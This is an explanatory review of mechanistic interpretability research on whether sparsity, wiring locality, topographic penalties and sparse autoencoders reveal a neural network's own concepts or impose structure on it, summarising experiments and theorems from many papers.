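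Gao and colleagues tried to explain a dense model without changing it. They trained a sparse model alongside it and used small networks called bridges to translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they found a channel that encodes the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model's activations, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model already distinguished the two kinds of quotation mark, and that the sparse model made the distinction easier to find.

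Yan and colleagues approximated each weight matrix in GPT-2's main layers as the product of two sparse matrices, which creates a new set of units between them, each with few connections. After they adjusted the nonzero values with further training, the model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the model they had trained with sparse weights from the start. The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training that sparse model. The converted model's circuits were sufficient and necessary on all four tasks, including the two where the other model's circuits had failed. This supports the view that sparsity can reveal structure that a dense network has already learned, although the further training may have changed that structure. The new units were not always readable or independent of one another, and Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each one stands for a single concept.

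## Does keeping connections short produce readable modules?

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers limit the number of connections, regardless of their length. Connections in an ordinary network have no length, because the units have no positions. Swapping the order of two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the output nor the L1 norm of the weights. In a brain, position matters because a longer nerve fibre takes up more space, uses more energy and delays the signal.

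Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) suggested in *Seeing is Believing* that this cost explains why brains are so modular, with groups of neurons connected mainly to one another. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, adds a similar cost to artificial networks. Locality here refers to the units inside the network, not to windows on the input.

### A price on wire length

The method spaces the units of each layer evenly along a line, at positions x from 0 to 1, and stacks the layers a distance y apart. A connection from a unit at x to a unit at x′ in the next layer has the length

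d = A|x − x′| + y,

where A determines how much sideways distance counts. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ(Σ d|w| + Σ y|b|),

where w stands for the weights, b for the biases and λ for the strength of the penalty. If A is zero, every connection has length y, and the penalty is just λy times the L1 of all the weights and biases. Plain L1 is therefore the right control for the effect of locality. The comparison also has to allow for strength. With A = 2 and y = 0.1, which Liu and colleagues used for several tasks, a connection between two randomly placed units has an average length of about 0.77. Setting A to zero cuts every length to 0.1, so the whole penalty becomes much weaker unless λ rises to compensate.

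Training can leave long connections in place because it changes weights gradually, and no small change can move a unit to a better position. About every 200 steps, the method therefore takes the most strongly connected units in each layer and swaps each one with another unit in that layer, choosing the swap that shortens the wiring most. Swaps change only the units' positions, so they don't change the function the network computes.

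Unlike the swaps, the length penalty can change what the network computes. Suppose a unit detects a feature from one input at the left edge, and four units in the next layer use that feature, one at the left edge and three halfway across. All weights are 1, and other connections hold the input and those four units in place. Sharing one detector takes five weights, while having one on the left and a copy halfway across takes six, so L1 favours sharing. With the lengths above, the length penalty is at least 2.5 for a shared detector, wherever it is placed, and 1.6 for two detectors. The length penalty therefore favours two detectors, which makes the two sides more independent but gives the network no new concept.

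### What the method found in small networks

Liu and colleagues first trained networks to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ from four numbers. The full method produced a network whose connections, when drawn, formed two parallel modules. With L1 alone, the network was fairly sparse but not modular, and its error was higher. When the researchers deleted small weights after training, the networks trained with the length penalty gave the best balance between size and accuracy, with or without swaps. Locality therefore seems to have made the network both sparser and more modular in this example.

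Other formulas had a known structure that the network could match. When one output depended on x₁ and x₃ and the other on x₂ and x₄, the network split into two separate parts. When three outputs were sums of squares, one layer had three active units, one for each of x₁², x₂² and x₃². To compute the distance between two points, a network used a single unit in one layer, and that unit closely followed the squared distance. These units pass the matching test of emergence, because the researchers knew the formulas. But the researchers reported errors only with and without the full method, so L1 alone might have produced some of the same units. The full method's errors were small, though on two of the three formulas they were roughly 8 and 11 times as high as with ordinary training.

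In the modular addition task, the network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. The trained network had three modules, two of which arranged the numbers in a circle. In earlier studies, researchers had to process a network's activations to see such circles, but here the circles lined up with individual units. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because they also applied an L1 penalty to the numbers' codes, so the alignment may come more from sparsity than from locality.

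Removing any one of the three modules cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. This drop suggests that each module did only part of the calculation, so separate wiring did not make the modules independent. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters whose majority corrects errors, but if each module could find the answer alone, the other two would still agree on it after one was removed.

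On handwritten digits, the method lowered accuracy only from 98.5% to 98.0%. The network dropped the connections to border pixels that are always blank, and the swaps placed the output units for 1 and 7 side by side. Most weights in the middle layer were negative, which suggests that the network recognises a digit partly by the absence of certain patterns. In a small transformer trained to infer the slope of a line from an example, pairs of neurons encoded the slope nonlinearly and no single neuron gave it, so a network with a tidy diagram can still contain units that are hard to interpret.

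The clearest modules with everyday names come from agents trained to move around small grids. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used a similar distance penalty and swaps. They found separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement, plus a third for depth in a three-dimensional grid, and checked what each module did by editing its weights. Networks trained without the distance penalty or without the swaps were less modular. However, the agents received the coordinates of objects as separate numbers and had a separate action for each direction, so the task was already divided by axis. Stronger penalties also moderately lowered the agents' success rate, and the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles.

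### Comparisons with plain L1

In a follow-up, *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) asked whether neurons that do similar jobs end up close together. They placed 400 neurons of a recurrent network on a 20 × 20 grid and trained it on 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. They grouped the neurons by how much their activity varied on each task, and counted a neuron as isolated if none of its eight neighbours was in its group.

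They shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times to see what chance would produce. In networks trained with L1 or with no penalty, the arrangement of these neurons looked like the shuffled ones. Only the length penalty with swaps gave clearly fewer isolated neurons and more compact groups than shuffling did. Neurons could be grouped by function in all three kinds of network, so the length penalty with swaps mainly changed where those neurons were.

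The follow-up also varied the strength of the penalty, which gives a fairer comparison with L1 than a single pair of networks would. On the two-dimensional grid, the method achieved lower error than L1 for the same number of active neurons or the same total wire length. When the researchers arranged the neurons in a line, or used a harder set of 84 tasks, it only matched L1. Locality therefore does not reliably produce the extra sparsity seen in the first formula experiment.

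Shorter connections might still help software find circuits. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained five versions of a digit classifier and searched each for a circuit that detects closed loops. The search ran the network on a 3, replaced one activation at a time with its value from a run on an 8, and kept the units whose replacement brought the output closest to the output for the 8. It also used 5s and 6s. A second search used pairs such as 9 and 4 to look for a circuit that detects straight lines. The table gives the remaining difference in the output scores, where lower is better, with 95% confidence intervals.

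| Training | Loops | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with length penalty and swaps | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 |
| L1 with length penalty | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 |

Most of the improvement came from L1. Adding locality helped with loops but made no clear difference with straight lines. Even for loops, the full method's circuit was only slightly more accurate at telling 3s from 8s than the circuit from L1 alone (97.0% compared with 96.1%). It kept only 1.4% of the connections, compared with 4.5% for L1, but the search was less than 1% faster. The scores depend on how large each network's outputs are, so a penalty that shrinks the weights could lower them without improving the circuit. Nainani warns that making a network so sparse might push several unrelated features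 into each remaining neuron, which this test would not detect.

### Rewarding neighbours for behaving alike

Researchers mostly impose locality on larger models indirectly. They assign units positions on a sheet and encourage neighbours to behave alike, as neighbouring neurons in the cortex often do. Neuroscientists call this arrangement topographic. The researchers treat it as a proxy for short wiring because similar units often need to communicate, but the models can keep all their long connections.

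Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, built a language model similar to the smallest GPT-2, with 12 transformer blocks. They put the 784 outputs of each attention layer and each layer of neurons on a 28 × 28 grid. The penalty for a layer is

½(1 − corr(r, c)),

where r lists how strongly the activations of each pair of units are correlated, and c lists one divided by the distance between the two units. The penalty is 0 if closer pairs are more alike in exact proportion, and 0.5 if distance and likeness are unrelated. Training adds 2.5 times this penalty for every layer to the usual error in predicting the next token.

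In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) applied a penalty to weights instead of activations. They lay out each layer's units on a sheet, so the weights from any one input form a picture, which they then blur. The penalty is

−τ × the average cosine similarity between each picture and its blurred copy,

where τ sets the strength. The similarity is high when the picture is smooth, which means that neighbouring units have similar weights.

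*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024) changes the attention layers instead of adding a penalty. Attention normally compares two tokens by multiplying matching entries of two lists, called the query and the key. Topoformer instead multiplies each key entry by the sum of a small neighbourhood of query entries, and each output of the layer receives input only from nearby units. The model is trained on the usual task of filling in hidden words.

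| Model | Size | Clusters | Performance, compared with a version without locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 12 blocks, 784 units per grid | Nouns and verbs | Grammar: 71% against 76%; general language tasks: 68% against 65% |
| TopoNets, images | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer | Faces and bodies together, scenes apart | About 3% lower in a matched test, but up to 25% lower with the strongest penalty |
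| TopoNets, language | 125 million weights | Units that combine words over short or long stretches | Close to the ordinary model on grammar |
| Topoformer | 16 layers | Animate or inanimate, concrete or abstract, visual or motor | General language tasks: 75.3 against 76.9 |

Rathi and colleagues measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near 1 if neighbouring units have similar preferences and near 0 if the preferences are scattered. Moran's I for the preference between nouns and verbs was 0.48 in TopoLM and 0.11 in the same model without the penalty. On a second set of words, TopoLM scored 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, a difference that also appears in brain scans. A region that stood for "noun" should separate "idea" from "think" as well as it separates "hammer" from "kick". These regions seem to respond to something narrower that coincides with the noun-verb distinction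 when the words are concrete.

The units in a smooth map may not have real preferences. When Rathi and colleagues gave the noun and verb test to Topoformer, they measured clustering of 0.66, higher than TopoLM's, but only about a tenth of the units reliably preferred nouns or verbs. Binhuraib and colleagues likewise found clear maps of the difference between animate and inanimate sentences, although the average activity patterns for the two were very similar.

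The largest of these models, described in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026), puts vision, hearing and language on one sheet. It is Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model with about three billion weights, trained further with a penalty for unlike neighbours. It developed regions that prefer faces, scenes, voices or meaningful sentences, and activating or suppressing a region selectively biased or impaired the matching kind of perception. But the preferences can be weak. In the face region, the average response to faces was only about a third of a standard deviation above the average response to other things, so the two sets of responses must overlap a lot.

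A cluster in these models is best understood as a region of related units. An analyst can use it to decide where to look for a concept, and sometimes which part of the model to switch off, but each unit inside it may still respond to many things. The penalties also push neighbouring units towards duplicating one another. Deb and colleagues found that stronger topography went with activity that varied in fewer independent ways, and their models lost less accuracy when small weights were deleted. The representation does change, but making it more repetitive does not give more concepts a unit of their own.

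### Separate structure without separate function

Networks form some modules even when training doesn't penalise long connections. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that pruned networks often divided into groups more cleanly than all 320 random rearrangements of their weights, though they were still "rather monolithic". *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) grouped the neurons of ordinary networks by their connections and found signs that some groups specialised. These findings don't establish that making the groups more separate will make their functions more separate.

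Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this with two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each. Each module saw a different handwritten digit, and the network had to report one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or both even. This task is about as favourable to specialisation as one could design, because each module could in principle identify its own digit and send the other only a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

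The neurons inside each module were fully connected, while a fraction p of the possible connections between modules existed. The researchers measured structural separation with

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is 0 if every connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the modules become isolated. They measured functional separation in three ways: by training a new readout to identify each digit from each module's activity, by removing one module from a readout trained on both, and by checking how a module's activity changed when one digit stayed fixed and the other varied.

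All three measures rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum. They stayed low even at values above 0.4, which researchers would usually call very modular. This is partly because a Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 1/9 in the formula, which leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Those connections can carry far more than one bit, so each module can learn about both digits. Cutting them to one in each direction raises Q to 0.498.

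Specialisation also depended on the data and on the network's spare capacity. It disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, because knowing one helped to identify the other. If both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to identify both digits alone. A specialised module's role could also change over time. In networks with many connections between the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, so a label that fits a module at first may later be wrong.

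Béna and Goodman fixed the modules in advance, used small networks, and acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structure. Their results are compatible with the successes of brain-inspired modular training, which came from problems with separable parts and from penalties strong enough to remove almost all long connections. But they suggest that the same penalty would be less effective for correlated concepts or in a network with plenty of spare capacity. Similarly, in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks that had to remember two independent things kept mixing them until the researchers penalised the information shared between the two groups of neurons.

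Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, argue that modules should compete for inputs, because separating them in the architecture does not guarantee that they take on meaningful roles. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest activity stays on. One term in the training objective encourages a clear winner for each image, and another encourages all four modules to win equally often. No term uses the image's label to choose the module.

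They then measured how much information, in nats, the winning module gives about an image's class. The maximum for four equally used modules is 1.39. The value was 0.04 for an ordinary network, 0.05 for one trained to keep its connections within modules, and 0.65 with competition. Accuracy at sorting photographs into 100 classes was about 58% in all three cases. Related classes, such as breeds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

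The measure favours their method, however, because the method trains the network to choose clear winners and the measure records which module wins. Ablation gives a less one-sided result. The researchers switched off each module and compared the loss of accuracy on the classes it usually won with the loss on other classes. In the layer used for the main comparison, the difference was 11.0 percentage points with competition, 10.6 in the ordinary network and 21.9 in the network with separated connections. In the next layer, competition produced the largest difference, at 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network and 13.9 with separated connections. Separated connections therefore produced some specialisation, but a few modules handled most of the classes. Competition spread the classes evenly through activation sparsity, since three of the four modules are off for every image,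 rather than through short or missing connections.

### Whether locality adds anything

Most of this evidence suggests that locality arranges features the network would have learned anyway. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained their model further without the spatial penalty, and it matched the response profiles of human brain regions about as well as the version with the penalty. Arranging features doesn't require special training. Deb and colleagues describe earlier methods that rearrange the units of a trained network into smooth maps without changing its representations.

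In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) tested more directly whether locality makes single neurons readable. They trained small vision transformers on 100 classes of photographs and penalised the squared difference between the weights of neighbouring units. Their monosemanticity score is 1 if a neuron responds to a single class and 0 if it responds equally to all. The strongest penalty barely changed the score, from 0.234 to 0.236, and lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 59.6%. The score measures selectivity only for whole classes, so it could miss a neuron that became more selective for fur or wheels.

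The penalty changed how groups of neurons affected the output. For each class, the researchers copied the activations of the 16 neurons that responded most strongly to it from an image of that class into the network's run on another image. Without the penalty, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random neurons, and with the penalty it changed the output 2.79 times as much. Ranka and colleagues conclude that locality concentrates circuits in space, but the 16 neurons were only about 6% closer together than in the ordinary network and remained scattered over most of the sheet. The penalty also makes some units more alike, so the ratio may have risen because their effects add up better.

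Locality therefore adds less to readability than L1 or competition between modules. Its clearest benefit is that people can see which units work together, which is useful in a network small enough to draw. In a large model, grouping units after training could provide some of the same benefit without reducing accuracy. The length penalty may help more in large models, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on small problems, and the larger topographic models reward similarity between neighbouring units without penalizing long connections.

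## Do sparse autoencoders find a network's concepts or impose their own?

Analysts can also leave the network unchanged and use a separate tool that favors sparsity, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to do dictionary learning on the network's activations. If the directions the SAE learns match concepts, the network may already have represented those concepts across many units. But because the SAE itself favors sparsity, it could also produce readable features that the network doesn't use in its computation.

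### How an SAE works

Let x be the list of activations in one layer of a language model for one token. An SAE turns x into a list of feature strengths z, and turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + c), x̂ = Dz + b.

The encoder E determines when each feature is active, and each column of the decoder D is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts E, D and the constants to minimise the average of

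‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the squared error. The second is the L1 norm of the feature strengths, which are never negative. An SAE usually has many more features than x has entries, because it is meant to undo superposition. Some SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a different rule. TopK keeps the k strongest features for each token, BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

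Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made SAEs popular with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained an SAE on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The SAE split the neurons' activity into more than 4,000 features, which responded to things such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Raters found the features clearer than the neurons. Asking raters is the least demanding test of emergence, but the experiments on the Arabic-script feature showed that at least one feature also influences what a model writes.

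Clear features can come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Heap and co-workers, who found that SAEs produce features even from transformers with random weights.

### Recovering planted features

Many researchers take low reconstruction error as a sign that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. They then checked whether each true direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the closest direction the SAE had learned.

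Besides TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, they tested Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

| How often true features occur | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by the other three types | Variance explained by those three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 99.9% | Almost none | About 67% |
| Some far more often than others | 43% | 7 to 9% | About 71% |

In the second setting, the rarest features occurred about three times in a million data points and the most common about six times in a hundred. The SAEs recovered few besides the most common ones. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance even when most of its features are wrong.

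TopK's success in the first setting shows that the data contained enough information. Part of the difficulty is that the encoder measures each feature in a single step. With 20 directions active in 100 dimensions, and all strengths set to 1 for simplicity, chance overlaps give an inactive direction a false signal of about √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive directions will look at least as strong as a typical active one. So an encoder that only measured the activation along each true direction would often pick the wrong features.

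This test also left out the correlations between real features. Korznikov and colleagues repeated it on a benchmark with correlated features, with a target of 20 active features. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other autoencoders.

Sometimes no tool could recover the features from the activations alone, because features stored in opposite directions partly cancel when both are active, as in the toy models of superposition. In an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, two such features have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, but an SAE returns 0.2 and 0. The stronger feature then looks weaker than an unaffected one of strength 0.5. The paper proves that SAEs can recover the features if they are so rare that two are almost never active together.

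### Nearly as good with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers score SAEs indirectly. Korznikov and colleagues tested three of these scores, along with the variance explained, by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. If the scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, these partly random SAEs should score much lower than fully trained ones.

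The experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and autoencoders with 73,728 features for the layer's 2,304 dimensions. The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active features, averaged over three random seeds.

| Version | What training can still learn | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
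| Frozen decoder | When each feature is active | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | When each feature is active, and small changes to its direction | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | Directions, and the threshold for activity | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most relevant feature. Random guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures how well copying feature values from one word to another changes one fact without changing others. For example, copying values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with Paris.

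The interpretability score measures how well a description written by a language model predicts which passages activate a feature, as did the earlier score for neurons in a language model with sparse activations. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. Even with the frozen encoder, where random weights largely determine which tokens activate a feature, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. With tens of thousands of features, some will activate on a recognisable theme by chance.

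No single baseline does well on everything, so the best scores make the baselines look closer to trained SAEs than they are. The frozen decoder is best at probing but poor at editing. Across 30 comparisons covering other layers and another model, the trained SAE was significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

The soft-frozen decoder, which did best overall, is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That leaves a component of length 0.6 that training can point anywhere, so a feature can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept's direction. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of only 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept's direction lying within the allowed range is practically zero,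 but this rules out only close alignment, not partial alignment. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which shrinks the free component to 0.31, the variance explained fell to 69.1%, but the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

The scores are part of the problem. On the language model Llama-3-8B, one baseline failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring 0.5 on probing, but its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so a tool that changes nothing can score about 0.5.

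*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much such scores vary when the same SAE is tested repeatedly. For a single SAE on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, two runs of the probing test had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The 0.03 gap between the trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder is therefore too small to interpret, though averaging over seeds helps somewhat. The threshold for the interpretability score was 0.016, so the gap in that score is probably real but small. Two other popular scores, which measure the effect of removing selected features, could fall as training went on, as if training made the SAE worse.

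Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than of SAEs themselves. High scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's own features, but clearly beating all three baselines would be stronger evidence.

### Unstable features and substitute mechanisms

If features belong to the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* treats this as a minimum requirement and cites Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs differing only in their random seed learn different features. Other researchers have found fairly stable directions with TopK SAEs, but the paper proves that stable directions do not guarantee stable codes. It attributes the instability to dictionaries that waste space on pairs of opposite directions, features too similar to tell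 apart when they occur together, and simple encoders. SAEs modified to address these problems were more stable. Stability alone would not show that the features belong to the network, since two SAEs might agree because their shared prior distorts the activations in the same way.

The risk grows when the sparse tool replaces part of the network's computation. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. It may predict the output correctly but compute it differently than the layer does. Olah (2025) gives a small example, which he describes as preliminary, in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*.

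The original layer computes the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns the same method. Olah then repeated one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs p. The penalty favors this feature because it reduces the number of active features needed to handle p from three to one.

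The transcoder gives the correct output for p, but it computes that output differently from the original layer. Suppose the new feature's strength is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2, and no other feature is active. For p, the strength is 1, which gives the correct output (1, 1, 1, …). If the first input drops to 0.9, the strength also drops to 0.9 and the output becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, …), when it should be (0.9, 1, 1, …). The original layer never mixes its inputs in this way. An analyst who trusted the transcoder would conclude that the layer had memorised p.

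Olah therefore tried to fix the problem by penalising any difference in how the layer's and the transcoder's outputs respond to small changes in the input. The memorised feature disappeared, though some of the other features remained slightly mixed. In a real network, superposition would blur these responses, so Olah does not recommend matching them perfectly. An ordinary SAE is less prone to the original problem because it only describes activations and leaves the network's own computation in place.

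### Why "animal" and "dog" cannot both survive

Some distortions follow directly from the L1 penalty. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" by two perpendicular directions of length 1. A text about a cat activates the first, and a text about a dog activates both. The natural dictionary has one feature for each direction. On a dog text, both features are active with strength 1, so the L1 norm is 2.

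If the "dog" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct a dog text perfectly by itself, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The number of features and the error are the same, but the L1 is lower. The "animal" feature is no longer active on dogs, so it now means "an animal other than a dog". Researchers call this absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not respond to "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed the "starts with S" direction.

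If the SAE has room for more features, it can do the same for cats, horses and every other animal, until no general "animal" feature remains. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split in a larger SAE into features for digits, letters and other kinds of base64 text.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) proved a general rule that covers these cases. At an optimum of the L1 objective, no feature is active only when another feature is active. The proof shifts one feature's values so that they average zero over all the data, then rescales them so that the lowest is −1. If the two features' directions have a cosine similarity of s, the dictionary can be optimal only if −s lies within the range of these rescaled values that occur while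 the other feature is off.

For two rare, unrelated features, this range runs from −1 to well above 1, so their directions can be at any angle to each other. But whenever "animal" is off, "dog" is off too, so its value is always −1. The rule then requires s = 1, so the two directions are identical. Features that keep their full range while others are off pass the test, much as range independence favoured separate neurons in small networks. Mutually exclusive categories also pass if their directions are at right angles, and both splitting and absorption turn a hierarchy into such categories.

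If an SAE finds features for breeds of dog but none for "dog", the network may still represent dogs in general. Dorrell's result implies that the L1 penalty would remove the "dog" feature whether or not it does.

Dorrell checked the rule on an SAE trained on GPT-2. No pair among 3,700 features violated it on the kind of text used for training, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loanwords was active so widely in French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. This suggests that real SAEs come close enough to the optimum for the rule to matter, although Dorrell's theory leaves out the limits an encoder imposes.

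By the same reasoning, making an SAE larger would not necessarily bring it closer to the network's concepts. Whenever two features combine to reconstruct a data point, a single feature pointing directly at that data point would have a lower L1 penalty. With unlimited features, an optimal SAE could therefore have one feature for every data point.

### Features that recur

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about larger SAEs. They assume that each of a language model's activations is a sum of at most K "atomic" features, drawn from a total of M. As in Hillar and Sommer's theorem, the features' directions must be distinct enough to determine the codes, and the data must cover every combination of K features well enough.

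Their theorem compares this dictionary with any other that also reproduces every activation exactly and has sufficiently distinct directions. The other dictionary must be identical, apart from order, if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It has the same number of features and the same limit on active ones.
- It has a lower limit on active features.
- It has fewer features in total, and a limit on active ones below 2K.

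For example, if there are 100,000 atomic features and at most 50 are active at once, any smaller dictionary that still works perfectly must allow at least 100 active features.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. If limited to very few words, this person might invent "sidewalktree", which describes the usual view in one word instead of two. But a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", and a sidewalk on its own needs another word. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once the person has to describe each on its own. The argument requires each thing to appear sometimes without the other, so it doesn't cover pairs like "dog" and "animal", because every dog is an animal.

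Real SAEs are probably smaller than the full list of atomic features, and they make errors. Under a second theorem, the recovery principle, a sufficiently good SAE with m features still finds the most common atoms. It is guaranteed to find any atom whose probability is at least a constant times the combined probability of all atoms outside the m most common. This guarantee is weak. If the probability of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², an SAE with 4,096 features is guaranteed to find only about √4,096 = 64 atoms, up to a constant factor. The theory still predicts that features will recur when the size of the SAE or its training data changes.

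To test this, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They counted two features as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the features for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs. When they matched features by when they were active instead of by direction, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

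They also trained SAEs of equal size on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Any two SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With PCA, the share was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. If the SAEs started from different random weights, these matches are hard to explain by chance, because random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7.

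### Do these results conflict with the seed results?

These results conflict with the view that SAE features are arbitrary, but not with the finding that many features change with the seed. The recovery principle covers only the most common atoms, so the rest of the dictionary can vary from run to run. Consistent with this, about 30% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features did not recur in all the larger ones, and common features were more likely to recur than rare ones. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues where feature frequencies varied, the SAEs also mostly recovered the common features. A direct check would be to train SAEs with different seeds and see whether they agree on common features and disagree on rare ones.

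The theorem assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible error. Three SAE types failed when all planted features were equally common, but they left a third of the variance unexplained. Their failure therefore does not refute the theorem either, though it does show that the assumption can fail even with the right settings.

Researchers disagree more sharply about splitting. Peng and colleagues predict that a general feature lost to splitting should return in a large enough SAE, and they found examples. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature responded to at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the closest equivalent still responded to all the "ah" words but to only 24% to 39% of the words in the other groups. With 131,072 features, a general feature for words starting with "a" again responded to at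 least 93% of each group, and the SAE also had separate features for the four groups.

The difference from Dorrell's result probably comes from the form of the prior. An L1 penalty grows with all activity, so keeping "animal" active on dogs always adds to it. TopK lets "animal" stay active without penalty as long as the total number of active features stays within k. Peng and colleagues used a higher k for their larger SAEs, and the dip disappeared when they gave the smaller ones the same k. Splitting may therefore depend as much on how many features can be active as on how many there are. TopK with a large k is a better choice for finding an "animal" feature than a strong L1 penalty.

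Recurring features may still not be the network's own. The same text could produce the same features through any reasonable model, and none of these tests ablated a feature to see whether the model uses it. Peng and colleagues also compared their largest SAEs across the two embedding models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features had a match whose activity correlated at 0.7 or more, including features for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. These shared features are good candidates for human concepts because they do not depend on one model's quirks, but they are also the most likely to come from the statistics of text.

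### Other priors for the tool

The choice of SAE affects which concepts an analyst can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, while TopK SAEs suit concepts that differ in direction and all take up the same number of dimensions. Real concepts may not meet either condition. For example, language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, whereas other concepts need only one.

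A standard SAE has to cover such a circle with several one-way features, each for a different arc. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block sparsity instead. They divide the directions into small blocks and minimise

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

An active block counts the same toward sparsity however many of its directions are active, and the values inside it can be negative. A block of two directions can therefore represent all seven days of the week. The size of the block's activation shows whether the text concerns a day, and the activation's position within the block shows which day.

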